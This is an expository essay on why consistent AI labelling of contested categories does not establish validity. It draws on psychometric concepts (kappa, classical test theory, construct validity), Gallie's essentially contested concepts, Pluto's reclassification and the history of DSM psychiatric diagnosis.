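# Reliability without validity when AI applies contested categories

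## Reliability, validity and what an agreement score measures

Companies, hospitals and researchers use AI systems to sort cases into categories, such as posts that count as hate speech or patients who count as depressed. Many of these categories are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the definition or the boundary in ways that more careful labelling would not resolve. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) can still apply such a category to millions of cases and give the same case the same label nearly every time, but this consistency does not show that the labels are right. Psychologists who build tests of intelligence and personality faced this problem long before language models existed, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from their work.

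*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a language model scored answers consistently but matched human scores poorly. GPT-2, an old and weak model, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two other models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times using the same written rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no linear relation, and they were 23 points higher on average. Disagreement among the human scorers can hardly explain this, since the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.967. Both judges are small models from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how the best models of late 2026 would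 perform.

### Random error and systematic error

The 97.3% is a reliability figure in the psychologists' sense. (Tiwari's title uses the word more loosely, to mean trustworthiness.) Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling of the same cases gives the same labels. Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a label as a measure of what it is supposed to measure, for the use made of it. The construct is what the label is supposed to measure, such as depression or toxicity, which nobody can observe directly.

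Reliability reflects random error but not systematic error. Random error changes from one labelling to the next, so it lowers agreement, and averaging many labels shrinks it. Systematic error goes the same way each time, so repetition neither reveals nor cancels it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which returns the same maximum reading every time, though that reading has little to do with the water's temperature. Language models' training text over-represents majority viewpoints and common stereotypes, and Lin points out that a bias from that source pushes scores in a constant direction and so leaves test-retest agreement unchanged. Much of the judge's error in Tiwari's experiment was also systematic, so averaging its three scores could do almost nothing about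 a 23-point excess that was there every time.

### Two copies of a model and a thousand cases

Counting how often two labellers agree overstates their agreement when one label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will match most of the time without looking at the cases. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

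Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have some condition. Two copies of a model flag the same 150 people, 40 of whom have it.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Model does not flag | 60 | 790 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two copies agree with each other on every case, so p_o is 1. Each flags 15% of the people, so by chance they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of them. Therefore κ = (1 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 1.00.

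Either copy matches the truth on 40 + 790 = 830 cases, so p_o is 0.83. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Then κ = 0.05 / 0.22, or about 0.23. A labeller who never flagged anybody would match the truth on 90% of cases, with a κ of 0, so the raw figure of 83% is less impressive than it sounds.

Agreement can therefore be 1.00 even though the model misses 60 of the 100 people who have the condition and is wrong about 110 of the 150 it flags. Labellers with the same accuracy can show perfect agreement or almost no agreement beyond chance, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two labellers each catch 40% of the true cases and wrongly flag about 12% of the others, as the model does, but err independently of each other on every case. Each still has a κ of about 0.23 with the truth, but they agree with each other on about 759 cases in 1,000, which gives a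 κ of 0.05.

Labellers like the pair that hardly agrees are more useful in large numbers than copies of the first model. With enough of them, about 40% will flag each true case and about 12% will flag each of the other cases, so a cutoff between those two percentages will classify nearly everyone correctly. Adding copies of the first model doesn't improve accuracy, because even a thousand of them would return the same 150 flags.

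### The ceiling that reliability sets

None of this makes reliability worthless. A labeller whose answers are mostly noise cannot track anything, and classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, puts a number on how much the noise costs. The theory splits each score into a true score and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in true scores. If the random error has nothing to do with some other quantity Y, it follows that

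correlation of the score with Y = (correlation of the true score with Y) × √reliability

Because the first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. In Lin's example, a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured criterion.

The thousand cases fit the formula. When two labellers flag at the same rate, κ equals the ordinary correlation between them, so the independent pair has a reliability of about 0.054. The square root of that, 0.23, is the ceiling on each labeller's correlation with the truth. Their actual correlation equals it because their only errors are random. For the two copies, the ceiling rises to 1.00, which allows a higher correlation with the truth but doesn't produce one, and the actual correlation stays at 0.23.

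Part of the trouble is that the term "true score" is misleading. A true score is the average score that the same test would give the same person over endless repetitions, so it includes any systematic error. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) pointed out that if a test measures the true score, then every test is valid, though only for its own true score. For an AI labeller, perfect reliability means only that the labels match that labeller's own average output.

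*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) goes further and argues that, as it defines the two terms, reliability and validity place no bound on each other for language models used as judges. The classical ceiling on validity still holds, because it is a result about correlations and random error. But when a model repeats itself 97% of the time, random error is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 1, so it barely limits validity.

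Some reliability statistics barely describe the labeller. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient that rises when the yes-or-no items of a test tend to go together. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the verdicts of the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring error. The value of 0.52 therefore describes the answers being marked, not the reliability of the judge.

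### What counts as evidence of validity

Agreement cannot establish validity, which needs other kinds of evidence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sorted these kinds, and later writers have mostly extended its list. For a model that reads people's posts and flags depression, content evidence concerns whether the material the model responds to covers the whole construct. A model that reacts only to sad words will miss people who have stopped sleeping or lost interest in everything. Predictive evidence concerns whether the flag forecasts something that matters later, such as a person seeking treatment. Comparing the flag with another measure taken at about the same time, such as an interview, tests what Cronbach and Meehl called concurrent validity.

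Construct validation is used when there is no criterion that everybody accepts, and it works by accumulating a pattern of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and of 0.45 with friends' ratings of "tenseness" favours anxiety. Such agreement with other indicators of the same construct is called convergent evidence. Negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims then make ambition an unlikely explanation. This is discriminant evidence, the absence of agreement with indicators of something else. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that high internal consistency, or agreement among the parts of a test, "may lower validity" if the theory of the trait does not call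 for it.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a general rule, which is probably the most useful idea here for anyone looking at AI labels. They describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. The two lie on one continuum, and a result's place on it depends on how independent the methods are. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, for example, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. The same ratings correlated 0.74 with the pupils' ratings of one another's honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The courtesy ratings were reliable, but they seem to have measured something closer to general approval than to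 courtesy.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, uses the term construct-irrelevant variance for reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. On a history exam written in difficult prose, for example, poor readers who know their history will consistently score too low. Messick also argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and acted on, not of the test itself, and that the evidence for it includes the consequences of use. Harm counts against validity only when it results from a fault in the measurement, as when those poor readers fail the history exam. Some measurement specialists objected that including values and social consequences overloads the concept, and Messick replied that score meanings had always involved values.

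Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, who had examined the true score, raised a more radical objection. *The concept of validity* (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Everything else on the list, from content to correlations, then becomes a way of finding out whether a test is valid rather than part of what validity is. This is appealing because it is hard to see how a test could measure an attribute that does not exist, whatever its scores correlate with. The same three researchers had been less settled a year earlier. *Validity and Truth* defined a test as valid when the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true, and then found that its truth depends on which theory of measurement one adopts, a choice that neither logic nor data forces.

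The model in the thousand cases can be judged differently under the two conceptions. It flags 40% of the people who have the condition and 12% of those who do not. If the condition causes this difference, the flags are valid in the causal sense, though poor. On Messick's view, their validity depends on how they will be used. A flag that is right 27% of the time might be adequate for offering a leaflet but not for prescribing a drug. The two conceptions differ more when the category is contested, because people may disagree about whether a word like "toxicity" refers to any single attribute. On the causal view, a test of an attribute that does not exist cannot be valid, however consistent its results. On Messick's view, a label could still be defended as adequate for a purpose, but its defenders would have to state and defend that purpose.

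### Three kinds of consistency in AI labels

Reports that an AI system is "consistent" can refer to its agreement with itself, with other models, or with people.

Self-consistency is the easiest kind of agreement to get from a model. Language models choose each next word from a range of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely word, which, as Lin notes, gives nearly perfect agreement between runs. High self-consistency may therefore reflect the temperature setting. In some tests that Lin reviews, changing the option labels or the order of definitions in a prompt made models change their answers more than 70% of the time, and an updated version of a model may respond differently to the same prompt. A finding that a model gives the same label every time usually applies only to the version,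 prompt and settings tested.

A second human rater adds evidence because they may make different mistakes from the first. Copies of one model have the same learned parameters, so given the same input they compute the same probabilities, and their answers differ only because the model chooses words partly at random. A second copy or a repeated run therefore tests for random error but not for anything the model learned wrongly. Lin points out that a researcher who treats 1,000 outputs of one model as 1,000 independent participants will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

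Different models are better than copies, though by less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label, the one treated as the right answer, was the majority vote of 100 people. To work out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

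effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391 the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same sort could never bring it above about 2.6. For exact copies φ is 1, and the formula gives one vote whatever the value of k. Even unanimity meant less than it seemed to: when all nine models agreed they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, where nine independent judges of their accuracy would have been right on practically every case. An "error" here is a departure from the majority of 100 people, and some of these departures may be defensible minority readings. That complicates the word "accuracy" but not the finding that the models depart together. Others have met the same pattern, as in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*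 (2026), where three capable models reproduced one mistake about what they were supposed to be measuring, and in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where model judges followed a pattern common to models more closely than they followed human judgment.

Agreement between models and people is the most informative of the three, because people and models differ more as methods than two models do. It is also what most evaluations report as accuracy. How informative it is depends on the human labels. Raters who learned from the same manual can share errors, much as copies of a model do, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is meant to validate. Their example was a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity", which was based partly on a patient having straightened a crooked desk blotter. They also described disputes over the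 construct itself. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

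## What would make a label correct when the category is disputed

Labellers can disagree because they dispute what a word like "aggressiveness" means, or for more ordinary reasons, such as missing information. What would count as a correct label depends on why they disagree.

### Four reasons why labellers disagree

Sometimes a category is clear but a particular case is hard to classify. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a picture is in oils or in tempera. Both know what the words mean, and a chemist could settle the question by testing a flake of the paint. If a model labels the picture from a photograph, its label may be factually wrong.

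Expert testing cannot settle a vague boundary. According to *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall, and measuring him to the millimetre would not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness calls these absolute borderline cases, to distinguish them from cases that people cannot decide only because of the means they are using. A case can be borderline without anyone disagreeing about it. People who agree that 200 cm is tall and 150 cm is not may all decline to classify 180 cm.

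A category can also have a clear definition and still be unvalidated, because nobody has shown that the labels capture what their name suggests. This is often true of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers test AI models. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, cite research from 2022 in which scores for "mathematical reasoning" rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and slightly under half had no validation. Research could help here, since evidence of the kinds that Cronbach and Meehl described might eventually support or discredit such a category.

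Research will not settle a dispute between people who weigh values differently. Gallie's best-known example is democracy, which can mean mainly that a majority of citizens can choose and remove the government, that citizens of any race, creed or sex can reach positions of leadership, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. One country might have free elections and a public that ignores politics between them, while another has busy local assemblies and a national government that nobody can vote out. Two people could know everything about both countries and still disagree about which is more democratic.

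Real categories, such as harassment, usually have several of these problems at once. An insult is a hard case if the reader doesn't know whether it passed between friends. The number of unwanted messages that amounts to harassment is vague. Perhaps nobody has checked a platform's flags against anything else. Some people care more about protecting the recipient, others about leaving room for harsh criticism. We can tell these problems apart by asking what would change the labellers' minds.

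### Gallie's conditions

Gallie explains his idea with an imaginary championship. The game is something like skittles, and each team has its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. There is no score and there are no judges. The title belongs to whoever plays the game best, and every team's supporters call their own side "the champions". An essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, works like this title and meets seven conditions:

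1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking its parts differently, and none of these descriptions is absurd at the outset.
4. The achievement is open, which means that changing circumstances can modify it in ways nobody can predict.
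5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. The rival uses derive from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties acknowledge.
7. It is at least plausible that competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

Conditions 1 to 5 define the concept. Gallie added the exemplar and the benefit of competition to answer the natural suspicion that the parties are using one word for two different things. If the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers had never learned from the same model of good play, they might be playing different games. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

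Gallie did not conclude that one use is as good as another. No general principle can rank the teams in his example, but a fine performance can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides, and the other teams' supporters can feel its force without being won over. He therefore thought such disputes were genuine, even though no argument would end them.

The openness condition is awkward for automated labelling because, as Gallie notes, one proper use of such a concept is "no sure guide" to the same person's next use, which may be equally proper in a new situation. For example, people raise and lower what they expect of a democracy as circumstances change. A model that keeps applying the boundary it learned from older texts is therefore more consistent than competent users of the word.

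Few of the categories that AI systems apply fit Gallie's account exactly, and he admitted that none of his own examples met all seven conditions precisely. His first condition, as he wrote it, requires a term that credits someone with an achievement, so "harassment" and "toxicity", which condemn, fail it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Gallie's account to "artificial general intelligence", a label that can fit a system under one definition but not another, but leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar. The imperfect fit matters little for labelling, because a difference in values is enough to make a category contested, whether or not it meets all seven conditions.

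### Four standards of correctness

A label for a contested category can still be right or wrong if someone specifies the standard for judging it. At least four standards are possible, and they require different evidence.

A label may be correct because of a fact about the case, such as whether a picture is painted in oils. Validity then requires evidence that the label changes when the fact does. That evidence can come from a direct check, such as a chemist's test of the paint, or, where nobody can observe the construct, from the indirect kinds of evidence that psychologists use. The causal view of validity held by Borsboom and colleagues applies to labels of this kind.

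A written rule can determine whether a label is correct. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026), a set of reasoning problems for language models, is a pure example of this standard. Its designers begin with stated facts, rules and priorities among the rules, and a program called a solver computes what follows. They add the English wording afterwards, and no language model is used to determine the answers. A label is correct if it follows from the facts and rules, and validity requires only that the labels be correct in unusual cases as well as common ones.

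That leaves open whether the rule is a good one. Wallach and colleagues separate the two questions with the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might define such text by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Whether a classifier finds those patterns is an operational question. People outside the team may have more to contribute to the conceptual question of whether the list captures demeaning text. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", so a classifier could follow the list perfectly and still miss every instance of this.

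**Fitness for a purpose.** Botanists classify a green bean as a fruit, but shoppers don't. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, use this example to argue that two classifications can be equally valid, each for its own purpose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes pragmatic measurement, in which researchers judge their measures of abstract concepts by whether the results have the right properties for the intended use. Validity in this sense requires a stated purpose and evidence that using the labels serves it, so a new purpose needs new evidence. Psychiatrists sometimes defend a diagnosis this way, as clinically useful whether or not it is valid in a stricter sense. People still have to choose the purpose. A language model can draft a dozen definitions of "trust" in a minute, but as *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out, it cannot determine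 which of them answers the research question.

A legitimate procedure can settle which label is correct. The mayor, for example, is whoever won the election, even if another candidate would have done the job better. Such a label is right if it reports the verdict faithfully and the verdict deserves its authority. Evidence of validity would have to cover both points, including whether the right body decided, followed its own rules and gave the people affected a hearing.

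### An age limit, a planet and a harassment rule

Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18. People's judgment doesn't suddenly change on that birthday, and a threshold of 17 or 19 would have been about as sensible. "Adult" is therefore an almost perfect label for legal status, which depends on date of birth, but a crude one for maturity, since some people of 17 are more mature than some people of 20.

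People usually defend the line at 18 by pointing out that it is the same for everybody, but that is only part of what makes it legitimate. Uniformity lets people know in advance where they stand, and it stops officials from judging their friends' children mature and other people's children immature. Suppose, though, that a model trained on past decisions learned to treat people as adults from 18 years and 43 days, and nobody announced it. That line would be just as uniform and no more arbitrary, but nobody would have any reason to accept it. The line at 18 was set by a legislature in a public law, it serves a purpose that requires a line somewhere, and voters can get it moved. Uniform application makes an arbitrary line legitimate only with this kind of support.

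In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, the main professional body for astronomers, voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to pull it nearly round, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last test and became a dwarf planet. The IAU (2006) announced that the definition had passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. Pluto's new status passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, at an assembly that more than 2,500 astronomers attended. A related proposal, on "Plutonian objects", failed by three votes.

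Suppose a model answers "dwarf planet" every time someone asks about Pluto. The answer is correct by the written rule, though the rule needed some interpretation. Asteroids share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter, so a literal reading of the orbit-clearing requirement would exclude both as planets. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, argues that the IAU never meant "the impossible standard of impeccable orbit clearing" and offers a numerical test that all eight planets pass. The rule also refers only to the Sun. According to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), this left out the roughly 6,000 worlds astronomers have found around other stars, and the IAU adopted a separate working definition for them in 2018.

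The answer looks weaker when judged by purpose. Metzger and colleagues argue that planetary scientists find it more useful to define planets by geological complexity, a definition that would also include many moons. One of the group, Alan Stern, led the mission to Pluto, so the group is not neutral. They also object to the vote. The IAU's by-laws required six months' notice of any scientific motion, but its leaders set the by-laws aside when they told the drafting committee to work in secret. A better-run vote would have met that complaint, but not their other objection, that scientists should never settle a classification by voting. The IAU could reply that the vote itself followed its statutes, under which a majority of members present and voting decides scientific resolutions, as it had explained beforehand.

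The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet has little to do with facts about Pluto. Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, quotes the planetary scientist Paul Byrne, who insists that Pluto is a planet but concedes that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto." In August 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, wanted Pluto's old status restored, according to n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026), but he was not reporting a new discovery about its orbit. The model's answer is correct as a report of the IAU's decision, but it gives no reason to think that Byrne has made a mistake about Pluto.

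A rule defining "harassment" can include cases that people wouldn't ordinarily call harassment and miss cases that they would. For example, a platform might define it as sending someone more than three messages in a day after they have asked the sender to stop. A traveller who sends an airline employee a fourth message about a lost suitcase would break this rule, though few people would call that harassment. Many would call it harassment if a stranger sent someone a single photograph of their front door, but that wouldn't break the rule. A model that applied the rule perfectly would therefore flag the traveller's message and not the photograph.

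Whether these labels are correct depends on what the platform uses them to report. The platform can truthfully tell the traveller, "You exceeded our limit on repeated contact," but if it tells him, "You harassed a member of our community," it accuses him of something the rule never tested for. A researcher who counted the flags to measure harassment on the platform would be wrong about both people. The platform might still have good reasons for its rule, which is easy to check and obey, but those reasons concern the rule's purpose, and somebody has to state them.

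### The objection that a label has nothing to miss

All this talk of standards may seem to dodge a simple point. If nobody can say what harassment or democracy really is, it is hard to see what a model could be getting wrong. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. To call a label invalid is to say that it misses something that would have made it right.
2. Only a fact about the case could make a label right.
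3. In a contested category, no such fact exists.
4. So a consistent label misses nothing, and the charge of invalidity is empty.

The argument has a serious precedent in operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the operations by which people measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this view in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with pointing out that, on the most extreme version, there is no point in asking whether a method of measurement is valid, because the method defines the concept and is therefore automatically valid. If "toxic" just means "scored above 0.8 by this model", the model cannot be wrong about what is toxic.

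The weak step is the claim that only a fact about the case could make a label right. Age limits are a counterexample, because no fact makes 18 the true beginning of adulthood, but once a legislature has set that limit, a label can be wrong. A system that estimates ages from faces and classifies every bearded 16-year-old as an adult is consistently wrong about them.

Labels can also fail to serve their purpose. Wallach and colleagues consider a system that measures demeaning text so that its operators can suppress it. The system might censor outputs that members of the demeaned groups had asked for, such as advice on writing about their own lives. If the operators wanted to protect those groups, we can tell that the labels failed by the operators' own standard without settling the true meaning of "demeaning".

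A further reply comes from the operationalist Bridgman, who held that different operations define different concepts and that, strictly, each should have its own name. By that principle, a company should call its score something like "the output of model 4.1 under prompt 12" rather than "toxicity", a word that people already use for other things. Few companies would want to sell a score under such a name, because customers pay for the ordinary word. But once a company uses the ordinary word, its label means more than the method that produced it, and we can again ask whether the method is valid.

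A critic can also point to a defective procedure. Suppose two platforms use the same cutoff for "abusive" posts. One chose it after consulting its users and setting up appeals, while the other uses it because an engineer never changed the default. Their labels would be identical, but users of the second platform would still have a complaint. If only a fair procedure could have made the labels right, the second platform's labels have no claim to be right. Some would call this unfairness, not invalidity. On the causal view that is the better word, but the complaint has just as much substance under either name.

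Even someone who accepts that only facts count should hesitate to conclude that it is empty to call a toxicity score invalid. On the causal view, if there is no such thing as toxicity, the score is invalid.

Facts can settle some cases of a contested category, because people who disagree about its boundary usually agree about many cases on either side. For example, a state that holds no elections, bars most of its people from office because of their race and allows them no part in public life fails all three of Gallie's descriptions of democracy. A model that called it a democracy every time would be wrong by the standards of every party to the dispute.

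The objection does succeed for some labels, such as those that claim nothing beyond their own method, as when a library shelves books by the colour of their spines. It also succeeds for absolute borderline cases. Neither "tall" nor "not tall" is a mistake for the man of 180 cm, so a model that always picks one cannot be faulted for not picking the other. Finally, the objection succeeds where the parties agree about the facts but no rule covers the case, their purposes conflict and no procedure has authority over them. A critic who then calls the model's label incorrect is only taking a side, and so is the model's owner in calling it accurate.

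## How psychiatry gained agreement without validating its diagnoses

No blood test or brain scan can yet show whether someone has depression or schizophrenia. Psychiatrists diagnose these conditions from what patients say and how they behave, and in the mid-twentieth century they often diagnosed the same person differently. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association tried to solve this with explicit written criteria, whose designers expected agreement to come first and evidence of validity later. Clinicians did come to agree more, though less than many people suppose. Later research, however, did not converge on a valid set of diagnoses. AI systems that diagnose mental disorders learn from labels based on these diagnoses.

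### Disagreement before 1980

In a 1949 study by Philip Ash, cited in Solomon's *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (2022), clinicians agreed on only about 20% of individual diagnoses. Psychiatrists disagreed partly because they had learned different theories. Those with psychoanalytic training looked for a psychological mechanism behind each symptom, while those with biological training did not. Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues recall in *DSM-5* (2013) that people often said a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained.

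Hospital statistics also differed between countries, and schizophrenia seemed to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a 1970 study that compared New York with London using interviews, videotapes and case records. The study found that London psychiatrists would have given many of New York's schizophrenia patients a different diagnosis, manic-depressive illness (now called bipolar disorder). This mattered for treatment because lithium helps people with manic-depressive illness but not people with schizophrenia.

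The transatlantic difference disappeared after 1980, when the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM-III. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) attributes the change to DSM-III's requirement of six months of continuous illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. This excluded the shorter illnesses that American psychiatrists, unlike British ones, had been counting as schizophrenia. Some patients with these shorter illnesses received a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which gave them a chance of being treated with lithium.

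Yet no evidence favoured six months over any other period, and the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-10, later used one month. Psychiatrists who applied the six-month requirement made diagnoses that were correct under the written rule, and they tended to agree with each other, but this did not show that the rule separated the illnesses in the right place.

### The evidence that was supposed to follow

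In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed testing a diagnosis with five kinds of evidence, which later writers called validators. Researchers would describe the typical symptoms, look for laboratory findings, check that they could tell the disorder apart from others, follow patients over the years to see whether their illnesses took a similar course, and find out whether the disorder ran in families.

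Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia. Patients with a poor outlook tended to have relatives with schizophrenia, while patients with a good outlook more often had relatives with mood disorders. They concluded that the patients with a good outlook did not have schizophrenia. The family studies gave new support for this conclusion because nothing in the lists of symptoms required the relatives to differ. The evidence was untidy, as Solomon notes, and some patients in each group had relatives with the disorder more typical of the other group. Robins and Guze took this as a sign that the criteria needed refining, and they expected later rounds of research to give cleaner results.

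*Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* reviews the work of the philosopher Nicholas Zautra, who says that Robins and Guze's method resembles Cronbach and Meehl's construct validation, but that psychiatrists never formally adopted the psychologists' version. Psychiatrists also had no laboratory findings to use, so in practice they had only four of Robins and Guze's five kinds of evidence.

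The St. Louis group wrote criteria for 14 diagnoses. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, built on them and expanded the list to 265. In *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, published in Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrists Ghaemi and Ruffalo describe the disagreement that followed. The St. Louis group held that reliability was meaningless without validity. Spitzer replied that nobody could test validity until clinicians agreed on who had each disorder. He had a point, because a study of a disorder's genetics is unlikely to find much if each hospital applies the diagnosis to different kinds of patients. But his plan depended on psychiatrists doing the later research and changing the categories that failed.

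### Five symptoms out of nine

The DSM's rule for major depression shows how a precise definition can group very different people together. A patient must have at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest. The other seven are a change in weight or appetite, a change in sleep, agitation or slowing down, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with ordinary life.

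A patient with low mood, insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration meets the rule for major depression. So does a patient who has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a night, has no appetite, paces the room and thinks about suicide. Hyman points out that two such patients may match on only one of the nine items, which here is sleep. But the manual counts insomnia and oversleeping as the same item, so these two patients have no symptoms in common.

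There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine items. The diagnosis also requires low mood or loss of interest, which rules out 29 of them and leaves 227. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (Fried, 2015) cites a study that found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with the diagnosis. The most common profile fitted 1.8% of them. The study found more than 227 profiles presumably because it recorded symptoms in finer detail than the manual does.

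A diagnosis can be valid even when patients' symptoms vary widely. Fried gives the example of general paresis, a diverse set of neurological and psychiatric symptoms that doctors had described by 1822. Researchers eventually traced these symptoms to the bacterium that causes syphilis, which showed that the patients had the same disease. Nobody has found a comparable cause for depression, and Fried doubts that one exists, because the symptoms of depression seem to cause each other. Insomnia, for example, leads to fatigue, which makes it hard to concentrate.

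Depression also has no natural cutoff. In the general population, people range from few symptoms to many, and Fried notes that those with fewer than five are often about as impaired as those with five or more. Blood pressure has no natural cutoff either, but doctors chose its thresholds using data on who later developed heart disease. When Hyman wrote, the five-symptom threshold for depression had no comparable support.

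### How much clinicians agree

The criteria might have helped clinicians agree even if they didn't pick out distinct diseases. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) tested whether clinicians using the manual's fifth edition agreed on diagnoses at 11 academic centres. To stay close to everyday practice, they accepted patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms. They included extra patients with rarer diagnoses, then weighted the results to match each clinic's usual mix. Each patient saw two randomly assigned clinicians on separate occasions. The clinicians, who didn't know about any earlier diagnosis, interviewed the patient in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

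Agreement varied a good deal between diagnoses, and sometimes between hospitals. These are some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | κ, all sites combined | κ at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
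| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

We can convert these figures into the chance that a second clinician would confirm a diagnosis. If both clinicians give the diagnosis to the same share p of patients, that chance is p + κ(1 − p). At the four adult sites that tested major depression, about 30% of patients received the diagnosis, so a second clinician would have confirmed it about 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 50% of the time. At the two sites that tested PTSD, about 44% of patients received the diagnosis, so a second clinician would have confirmed it about 0.44 + 0.67 × 0.56 = 82% of the time.

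The low reliability of depression diagnoses also limits what research can find. One clinician's diagnosis of major depression could not correlate above √0.28, or about 0.53, with a gene, a brain scan or a response to treatment.

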